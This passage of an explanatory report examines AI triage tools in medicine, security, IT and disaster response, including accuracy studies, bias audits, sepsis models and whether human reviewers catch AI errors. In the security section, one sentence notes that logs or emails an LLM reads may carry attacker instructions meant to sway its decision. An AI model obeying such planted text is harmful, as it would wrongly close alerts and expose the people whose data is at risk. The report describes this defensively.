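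- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress
- the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

No doctor stopped any of the 100 completed chats. The supervising doctor stepped in to address the patient three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. The doctors spoke to every patient afterwards to clear up any errors.

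Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The result also applies only to chats that a doctor was watching. Patients knew about the supervision, which may have changed how they behaved. A clinic could hardly afford to have a doctor watch every conversation.

### How good were AMIE's lists?

Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for analysis. Three doctors reviewed the patients' records eight weeks later to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first for 55 patients (56%), among the first three for 73 (about 75%) and among the first seven for 88 (90%). The 90% figure doesn't show that AMIE is more accurate than o1, because the emergency study allowed only five diagnoses and involved different patients.

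The reference standard may also favour AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient. If a suggestion influenced the clinician's diagnosis, AMIE was judged partly against its own answer. Accuracy tended to be higher for the 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnoses a test had confirmed. This influence could explain the difference, but so could easier cases among the 52.

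The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Reviewers who didn't know the source found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and consult the medical record and AMIE's transcript. The results don't show that the two were equally safe, because a study of 98 patients could miss a modest difference in safety.

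AMIE's confidence rose as the conversation went on, but it was no higher when the diagnosis was right than when it was wrong, so it was not a useful warning of errors.

Some evidence suggests that AMIE affected decisions, but it comes from the clinicians' own impressions. In 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the material, 75% called it helpful and 57% said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. They didn't have to show that the change was an improvement. The study had no comparison group of patients seen without AMIE, so it can't show whether patients fared better with it.

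The study provides even less evidence about urgency. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, so its rate of under-triage among real patients is unknown. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and those whose primary language was not English. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for video supervision. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

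### From a good list to a good decision

Doctors don't necessarily do better when they can use a model that does well on its own. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared o1-preview's scores with those from two earlier studies, in which some doctors could use GPT-4 and others had only their usual resources, such as internet searches. The table shows the median scores.

| | Five cases on managing a patient | Six cases on diagnosis |
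|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Doctors with usual resources | 34% | 74% |

Xing suggests that the doctors in the management cases may have deferred to GPT-4 without thinking for themselves, because their score with it was almost the same as the model's own. But similar averages don't show that the doctors gave the same answers as the model. In the diagnostic study, by contrast, which randomly assigned 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 16 points below the model and only 2 points above those who couldn't, which was not a significant improvement. This suggests that they often failed to benefit from the model.

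Doctors in these experiments had to decide when to consult the AI and what to ask it. A tool that checks their work automatically doesn't depend on those decisions.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the United States. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda had already tried putting decision trees in the patient record, which gave reminders for some common conditions but couldn't cope with the variety of problems that clinicians saw each day. Penda then built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

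WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a model that checks a clinician's notes in the background as the clinician types, then shows one of three signals. Green means the model found no problem. Yellow means a smaller concern, with advice the clinician can open. Red means a critical concern, and the alert appears automatically. The clinician makes the final decision.

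OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that clinicians with an AI copilot made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, in a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Both reductions are relative, so if clinicians without the copilot made diagnostic errors in 25 of every 100 visits, those with it would make them in 21. OpenAI made the model and helped run the study, but independent doctors judged the errors.

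These findings support the claim that clinicians decide better, but Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports that clinicians initially ignored more than 35% of the critical alerts, and that Penda's managers had to coach them and track which alerts they ignored. The improvement therefore came from the software and the coaching together, and a clinic that only installs the software may see less of it.

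The tool also seems to have made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. At those lengths, a clinician working eight hours without a break would see about 29 patients instead of 37, so patients in a busy clinic could wait longer for better care. Some of the fall in errors may come from the extra time.

Sofi reports no statistically significant difference in how patients said they had fared. Two patients died during the study, and both deaths might have been prevented if staff had acted on the AI's alerts. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red alerts. Two deaths are too few to estimate how many lives the tool might save, but they show that a correct alert may not protect a patient if staff don't act on it.

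### Did Penda's patients recover more often?

A later randomised trial set out to measure this by testing a newer version, AI Consult 2.0, at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. ReachMD reports that the researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers to use the AI, while the other 51 used the same record system without it. Randomising clinicians instead of patients meant that no clinician had to switch the AI on and off between patients or ignore what they had learned from it.

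The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The trial provides no clear evidence that patients fared better with the AI.

WEMU nevertheless reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while noting that it was not statistically significant. The figure matches the trial's adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which allows for differences between the two groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the odds of treatment failure could have been anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher with the AI. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, which is a good reason not to treat 23% as a measured fall in the number of patients whose treatment failed.

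A panel of six Kenyan family doctors rated diagnoses and treatment plans in the trial as better with AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also describes the tool as safe. But the panel graded the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them. A clinician who listens to every patient's chest but records it only when prompted would get a better grade without giving better care. The grades probably reflect both better decisions and better records.

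Even if the decisions improved, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, so few treatments fail in either group. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, around 14 times as many as took part. The tool costs 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify using it.

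The 14-day outcome would also miss some important benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up within two weeks, his treatment would have counted as a success under the trial's main outcome.

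## Which cases and patients are misjudged most, and why?

A tool with a low average error rate can still fail particular groups of patients. This happens mainly when the training data reflect unequal care, an irrelevant detail changes the model's output, the hospital differs from those that supplied the training data, or the illness doesn't yet look serious. Evidence is mixed on whether race or gender alone changes a tool's decision, and many tests have been too small to settle the question.

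### Models that learn from unequal care

A model trained to predict the triage levels that staff chose also learns the staff's mistakes, which don't affect all patients equally. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) cites several comparisons from the Californian audit by Sax and colleagues. Staff under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients, and Black men 41% more often than White women. They also under-triaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often.

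Ordinary testing can miss bias that a model has learned from staff decisions. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White patients all need urgent care, and that staff recognised this in 70 of the Black patients and 80 of the White patients. A model that copied these decisions perfectly would miss 30 Black and 20 White patients. If its developers scored it against the same decisions, it would appear to make no errors.

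Removing race from the inputs may not reduce racial bias, because other inputs can carry similar information. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) gives insurance, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing as examples. These can help predict a patient's outcome, but they can also reflect unequal treatment.

Developers can instead use later care, such as hospital admission, as the label. The model then stops copying the triage nurse, but it learns who received care, which may differ from who needed it. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a registry study of 598,911 heart attack admissions in which women received less aggressive tests and treatment than men of the same race. If staff don't send a seriously ill woman to intensive care, a model trained on intensive care admissions learns that patients like her are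 low-risk.

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) found that Black children visiting emergency departments had 14% lower odds of admission than White children with the same triage acuity (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.93). A model trained to predict admission gave the triage score more weight for Black children. The difference in admissions doesn't prove that Black children received too little care, since doctors may have admitted some White children unnecessarily. But a model trained on these admissions would learn the difference whatever its cause.

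Unequal numbers of patients do not fully explain why predictions differ by race. In a 2026 study of models that predict admission from the emergency department, summarised on Mila's *Aidan Licoppe* page, differences of about 1% remained for White and Hispanic patients, in opposite directions, after the researchers balanced the racial groups. The researchers called these effects large in statistical terms, but a shift of 1% would change the priority only of patients close to a threshold.

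### One stigmatising detail in the record

Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas tested whether a single detail in a patient's record could change which patient an LLM prioritized. They used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to form pairs of patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source LLMs chose which patient in each pair should be seen first. With neutral records, all three picked the patient who later deteriorated much more often than chance, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

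The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

| Detail | Effect on the patient who later deteriorated |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
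| Psychiatric history | Lost priority in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising instead of neutral wording | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harmful shift |

The first two figures are maximums, and results varied widely between models. But the "frequent visitor" label caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals.

The researchers suggest that LLMs absorb the stigma in clinical language. Staff often take "frequent flyers" less seriously, and a model trained on text about such patients may do the same. Alternatively, frequent visitors may be less likely to deteriorate on average, and the model may apply that average to a patient who is an exception. The test can't fully separate these explanations. It always attached the detail to the patient who got worse, so anything that lowered that patient's priority counted as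 harmful.

The wording comparisons also changed more than the tone. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe different medical situations, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from stigma. Recent injecting is still a poor reason to make a patient wait, because it can cause serious infections.

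The problem probably extends beyond these three models. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading LLMs on notes about four stigmatised conditions, including sickle cell disease and obesity, and found that stigmatising language skewed the models' decisions.

### The same model in another hospital

A model learns patterns from the hospitals that supplied its data, including which patients come, which tests staff order and how quickly results arrive. In a hospital with sicker patients or slower tests, the same score can correspond to a different risk. A model can also become less accurate within one hospital as the hospital's patients and working habits change.

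The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 the health records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Researchers at Michigan Medicine published an independent test in 2021, covering about 38,500 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the hospital's chosen alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It missed about 1,700 patients with sepsis and flagged about 7,000 patients, of whom about 6,100 didn't have it.

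Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63 when researchers tested it at a different hospital, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers and Epic also defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically useful.

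The original model's inputs included medication data such as antibiotics, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Doctors usually order antibiotics once they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on them may give staff no new information. In two county emergency departments in Houston, the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

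Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

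| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Georgia | MetroHealth, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Alert thresholds differed between sites, so a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Georgia or Ohio. The new version of the sepsis model beat the original at all four sites, but it performed worse in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came only from large specialist hospitals, than in Georgia and Ohio. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in patients with complex conditions and when it begins during a hospital stay.

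The last row of the table matters for triage. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a usable score was available. Counting these patients as missed would lower sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. Another evaluation of the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 when it scored whole hospital stays. When it scored each prediction separately, the AUC was only 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

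Using the model can also distort later measurements of its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis in the study by Wong and colleagues. The patient could then be counted as having sepsis partly because of the alert, which would make the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

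By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A review of outside tests of Epic's prediction tools covered only 34 sites, TechTarget reported. LLMs may cope better with a change of setting. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that they handled missing data and unfamiliar patient groups better than conventional machine learning did.

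### Early and unusual presentations

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product often under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases but never under-triaged the textbook emergencies. The paper distinguishes classic emergencies, which have an obvious warning sign such as sudden weakness on one side of the body, from evolving emergencies like asthma and ketoacidosis, in which each finding may look mild and the danger lies in how the patient is changing.

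Triage is difficult partly because it often relies on a single set of measurements. An oxygen level of 94% may be normal for a man with chronic lung disease but worrying for a woman whose level was 98% an hour ago. A tool that receives only the latest reading can't distinguish between these two patients.

Early illness can also look like minor illness. Suppose 1,000 patients have a fever and a fast pulse, and ten of them are developing sepsis. If nothing else distinguishes them, the correct estimate is a 1% risk for everyone. A hospital that escalates patients above 2% would miss all ten, even with a perfectly calibrated model. More training on the same information wouldn't help, but measuring the patients again might. At all four health systems, the median patient with sepsis met the criteria several hours after arrival. The Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so it can use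 measurements taken during those hours, but a tool that runs once at the front desk can't.

Unusual presentations are difficult because the training data contain few similar cases. Basu argues that software can be good at spotting heart attack risk but fail a woman who says she feels "just off". Such failures could add to existing inequalities. *EQUITRIAGE* cites research in which women under 50 admitted with a heart attack died in hospital at more than twice the rate of men of the same age. Late recognition is one possible cause, though differences in other illnesses could also contribute.

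### What the null results can rule out

Several studies found no clear effect of race or gender. In the ChatGPT Health test, among patients who needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the product under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and White patients in 16 of 112. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for White patients. The comparison of women with men produced the same numbers.

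The prompts stated race for Black patients but not for White patients, so the test compared a message containing the word "Black" with one that didn't mention race.

Wong and colleagues also checked the Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they attributed to how common sepsis was in each group. This evidence is useful because it comes from real patients, but some groups were very small. Among patients with sepsis, 30 at MetroHealth were Asian and 45 at Michigan were Hispanic. None of the four primary care studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed compared accuracy between groups.

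HospiMedica's *AI Models Identify Patient Groups at Risk of Being Mistreated* (2025) describes a study in Bergen, Norway, in which the referring department and diagnosis codes predicted human triage errors better than age and gender did. Error rates may still differ by age or gender, since this result only ranks the predictors.

Other tests have found an effect of race. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes a preprint by Wang, Wang and Yang, who tested teams of LLMs that discuss a case before deciding. Adding the word "Black" made the decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and less urgent in none. This is the opposite of the under-triage that Basu describes among human staff. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and a more urgent decision could be a correction or an unnecessary escalation.

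Changing only the word that identifies a patient's group tests whether a tool judges otherwise identical patients differently. Comparing missed emergencies between groups tests whether the tool works equally well for real patients, whose symptoms and notes may also differ. A tool could pass the first test but still miss more emergencies in some groups if nurses wrote less detailed notes about them.

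### How many urgent cases an audit needs

An audit of missed emergencies depends on the number of urgent patients in each group. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true under-triage rates, the number of urgent patients needed in each group is approximately

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The factor 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that 2% of all visitors are critically ill and that the smaller group makes up 10% of visits.

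| True under-triage rates | Urgent patients needed per group | Total visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | about 100,000 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | about 340,000 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,840 | about 1.9 million |

Halving the difference between groups roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. If the true rates were the 14.3% and 17.0% found in the ChatGPT Health test, an audit of real patients would need about 2,900 urgent cases per group to detect the difference. The test had 112 responses per group, from only 14 vignettes. With 30 urgent patients, as in MetroHealth's Asian group, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%.

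Tests that change one word can use far fewer cases, because each case is its own comparison. If the word has no effect, six changed decisions would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. A word that changed one decision in 20, always in the same direction, would produce six changes in about 120 different cases.

Tests that change only the patient's race can be too small to rule out bias. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* repeated 45 vignettes with the patient described as White or Black. Even if a model gave the same answer to both versions of every vignette, race could still change its answer in about 6% of cases.

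A hospital with 50,000 visits a year would need almost seven years to detect a difference between under-triage rates of 10% and 15%. By then it would probably have replaced or updated the model, so audits of real patients usually require several hospitals to pool their results.

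## What happens when AI sorts security alerts, IT faults and disaster casualties?

Security teams, IT staff and disaster responders face the same problem as an emergency department. They have too many cases, few of which are true emergencies, and each delay does harm. These fields differ most in how soon anyone finds out that the software was wrong.

### Security alerts and reported emails

Security software raises an alert when activity on a computer or account looks suspicious, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. Most alerts have a harmless explanation, because real attacks are rare.

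An AI triage tool typically begins by classifying the activity, for example as a possible stolen password. It then enriches the alert by adding facts from other systems, such as what the account can access, whether its owner is travelling and whether the same alert has appeared before. Finally, it closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

When an employee reports an email as phishing (a message meant to trick her into revealing a password or opening a harmful file), the tool follows similar steps. It examines the sender, links and attachments, and checks whether colleagues received the same message. Wrongly telling her that the email is safe can be worse than giving no answer, because she may then open a link she was right to distrust.

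Enrichment can introduce errors. If the company's records list an important database as a test machine, an alert about it may get a low priority. Tools can also miss attacks that develop over several steps. A login from a new place, a change to an email account's settings and a large download may each look harmless, so a tool that judges every alert separately could close all three. The asthma case in the ChatGPT Health test was similarly difficult because no single finding settled it.

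Agreement with analysts is a poor measure of whether such a tool is safe. If one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, a program that closed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.9% of the time and save nearly all of her working day, while missing every attack. A test therefore has to count the real attacks that the tool closed.

Counting the attacks an AI triage tool misses takes a lot of work. If one in 1,000 of the alerts it closes is a real attack, an analyst who rereads 300 of them at random has a 74% chance of finding no mistakes. She would have to reread about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A security team that checks a few dozen closed alerts a month will learn very little about how many attacks the tool misses.

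### Finding the cause of an IT fault

When an online service fails, engineers usually notice quickly. Root-cause analysis, which means finding the original fault among its many effects, is harder. A payment page may stop working because someone changed a database setting 20 minutes earlier, and that change can set off alerts in every system that uses the database.

Software can help engineers find the change that caused an IT fault. It collects error logs, performance measurements and a list of recent changes, then removes changes that came after the fault began or affected unrelated systems. It ranks the rest by how well each would explain the pattern of failures. An LLM can help by reading the logs and the engineers' descriptions of their changes. An engineer then tests the top-ranked changes, often by reversing one to see whether the service recovers.

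The measured accuracy of a diagnostic tool depends on how many possible causes it can list for each incident. A tool that includes the true cause in its top five for 80% of incidents may rank it first in far fewer.

A list without the true cause also wastes time. Suppose an engineer would need 60 minutes to find the cause alone, and checking each suspect takes 10 minutes. If the cause is equally likely to be any of the five suspects on the list, she finds it after an average of 30 minutes. If it isn't on the list, she spends 50 minutes on the wrong suspects and then 60 on her own search. The list saves time on average only if it contains the cause in more than 62.5% of incidents. An engineer who stops following the list after two failed checks would lose less time.

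Even the reference standard can be wrong. Engineers usually write a report on the cause after an incident, and a tool's suggestion may influence what they write. Restarting a server can also end a fault without revealing what caused it.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

In November 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a three-year competition to develop triage technology for disasters with more casualties than medics can examine in time. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) describe drones and ground robots that search the site and assess casualties from a distance, so that medics can go to the most urgent ones first. The machines look especially for conditions that kill quickly and that medics can treat on the spot, such as severe bleeding and blocked airways. In a separate contest, competitors used records from trauma centres to predict which patients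 would need life-saving treatment.

The casualties are actors and manikins with simulated injuries, so the organisers know the correct answer for each one, which researchers in a real emergency department often don't.

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Team Chiron used at the first event in 2024. The team's robot carried cameras, a microphone, radar and other sensors. Separate AI models used the sensor data to look for signs such as bleeding, laboured breathing, wounds and closed eyes. The models ran independently, so detecting an amputated leg with one model had no effect on the model that looked for severe bleeding.

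The team connected these models with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "head wound" to "eyes" means that a head wound affects whether the eyes are open. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete description of a casualty:

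**P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)**

When a sensor reports a finding, the network keeps only the descriptions that match that finding and recalculates the probability of everything else. This lets it work with missing data and infer a cause from a sign.

The team had no suitable data from real disasters, so it took the probabilities from interviews with three experts in emergency medicine. When the experts said one condition almost always caused another, the engineers entered a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. For a moderate link, they entered 0.4 to 0.6. The experts then reviewed the draft and challenged its assumptions.

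For example, the network gives a casualty with a head wound a 70% chance of having closed eyes. Suppose that 20 of 100 casualties have a head wound, and that 10% of the other 80 have their eyes closed. Then 14 casualties have a head wound and closed eyes, and 8 have closed eyes but no head wound. If a camera detects closed eyes, the chance of a head wound rises from 20% to 14 in 22, or 64%.

This calculation assumes the camera is right. Chiron's network treated each reported sign as certain because the separate models didn't output confidence estimates. If the camera's eye readings were correct only 80% of the time, the chance of a head wound in this example would be 37%, so treating the report as certain would greatly overstate the risk.

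### What the network added in the field

Rusiecki and colleagues report results for two missions with 20 casualties in total. The system had to report nine findings for each casualty, or 180 altogether.

| | Sensor models alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong findings | 30 | 75 |
| No answer | 125 | 9 |

The share of all findings that were correct rose from 14% to 53%, mostly because the system left fewer blank. Among the findings it reported, the share that were correct rose only from just under half to 56%, and the number of wrong findings more than doubled.

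Some of the correct answers may also have been easy guesses. The network was right about head injuries for 15 of 19 casualties, although the sensor models provided no information about the head. If most of the casualties had no head injury, a program that always answered "normal" could have done as well. For severe bleeding, where the only answers were "present" and "absent", the network was right for 12 of 19, compared with the nine or ten expected from tossing a coin. It did better on breathing, with 16 of 19 correct. These totals don't separate missed emergencies from false alarms.

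The 2024 scoring also encouraged guessing, because teams lost no points for wrong answers. In 2025 they lost points for many kinds of wrong answer, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for that year's event. Applying those penalties to the 2024 findings, without the bonuses for speed, gives the network 84 points and the sensor models alone 18, so the network would still have been well worth using. But it was right about alertness only 23 times and wrong 34 times, so the team would have scored 22 points more by leaving its alertness answers blank.

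The results exclude a third mission, a simulated plane crash, because the hardware failed before the mission began. Chiron finished fourth of 11 teams in 2024 and sixth of nine in 2025, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

### The 2026 final

The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. Teams first completed separate tests in finding casualties, triaging them rapidly, assessing injuries and measuring vital signs. The best teams then worked alongside medics.

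According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the final, half of the score for this teamwork depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located casualties and gave them an initial triage category. Another 30% depended on evacuation decisions, and 20% on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time. Teams earned a bonus if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario.

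RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the top prize of $1.5 million. Its drones searched open ground while robot dogs entered buildings. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains that the dogs estimated a casualty's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour and measured breathing from chest movement. Medics saw each casualty's location and condition on a phone or tablet and decided whom to treat or evacuate first.

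RoboScout and its medics found all the casualties, while medics working without robots found about half, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which draws on Ars Technica's reporting. The team also identified three casualties who had seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding.

*UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026), an article on the university's news site, quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying the competition had "decisively proven" that teams of humans and machines do better than any other approach. The comparison with unaided medics is good evidence that robots help people find casualties, but much weaker evidence about triage, because a team can find everyone and still send its medics to the wrong person first. We also can't tell from the comparison how much of the benefit came from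 the AI and how much from having drones overhead. People controlled RoboScout's machines by hand for almost 40% of each run, just within the limit for the bonus.

Simulated injuries are another limitation. An actor with a painted wound has a healthy person's circulation, so a robot that measures the actor's pulse accurately might not recognise someone in shock from blood loss. According to UA.News, programme manager Jeremy Pamplin said the teams still needed to check their models on data from real trauma patients.

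### How these settings differ from medicine

| | Medicine | Security alerts | IT faults | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the truth emerges | Hours to weeks later | Minutes to months later, or never | Usually when a repair works | When a medic examines the casualty |
| Can staff correct a wrong low priority? | Yes, if the patient returns or someone checks again | Yes, if the records still exist | Usually, because the fault continues | Only if someone reaches the casualty in time |
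| Does an adversary shape the input? | Rarely | Often | Rarely, unless an attack caused the fault | Rarely in a natural disaster, possibly in war |
| Who is harmed | The patient | The organisation and people whose data it holds | Users of the service | The casualty |

IT faults are the easiest of the four to learn from. If an engineer reverses the change at the top of the list and the service stays down, she knows within minutes that the suggestion was probably wrong. A medic can also discover an error quickly. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a RoboScout demonstration in which a medic treating a manikin with a severed arm cut away its clothes to apply a tourniquet and found a second wound bleeding heavily from the thigh. But medics can find such errors only in the casualties they reach, and the system's ranking helps determine who those are. If it gives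 a dying person a low priority, medics may not discover the mistake in time.

Security teams can wait much longer to discover a mistake. An intruder who has stolen a password has good reason to stay unnoticed, so after an alert is wrongly closed, there may be no further sign of trouble for months. Analysts can reopen the case if they still have the records, but they can't make data secret again once a thief has copied it.

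Past accuracy is also a less reliable guide for security tools than for tools that detect heart attacks, because attackers can change their methods when a tool starts to catch them. A tool that missed 2% of last year's attacks could miss many more this year, even if the software hasn't changed. An LLM has an additional weakness because the emails and logs it reads may contain text written by the attacker, including instructions meant to influence its decision.

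People harmed when a security alert is wrongly closed may also be unable to challenge the decision. A patient who gets worse at home can call an ambulance, and customers who can't pay will complain that the service is down. But people whose data an intruder has copied usually don't know there was an alert, so the security team can't rely on them to report the mistake.

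## Do the people who check the AI catch its mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes, but fewer than their own accuracy and the AI's would suggest. In studies, many clinicians follow wrong advice they are given, and those reading images can find fewer cancers when the software fails to flag them. Human review protects a patient only if the reviewer sees what the system missed, has time to act and is willing to disagree with the system. Without all three, a hospital can assign a reviewer to every case and still correct few errors.

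### When the clinician and the system miss the same patient

Suppose a triage system misses 10% of emergencies, the clinician who checks it misses 15%, and staff escalate a patient if either one recognises the emergency. If their misses are independent, 1.5% of emergencies get past both (15% of 10%). But if the clinician misses half of the emergencies that the system misses, 5% get past both.

| Per 1,000 emergencies | Unrelated misses | Overlapping misses |
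|---|---|---|
| Both recognise the emergency | 765 | 800 |
| Only the system misses it | 85 | 50 |
| Only the clinician misses it | 135 | 100 |
| Both miss it | 15 | 50 |

The system's accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is the clinician's. The two agree on 780 patients in the first column and 850 in the second, so a hospital that took agreement as a sign of safety would prefer the more dangerous pair.

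The AI and the people who check it are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1980s experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program. Each version went through a million tests, and the versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. In breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. An LLM may also share doctors' habits of thought, because it learned from text that people wrote.

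There is also evidence that doctors and LLMs make different mistakes. In a comparison on 2,133 vignettes, cited by Amoei and colleagues, doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than two models' errors differed from each other. A doctor may therefore be a better check on an LLM than a second LLM would be.

That advantage can shrink if the clinician or the model sees the other's answer first. In 58 sampled cases from a randomised trial, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A clinician who asks such a model for a second opinion may therefore get a repeat of her own diagnoses.

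### An audit of shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts an LLM:

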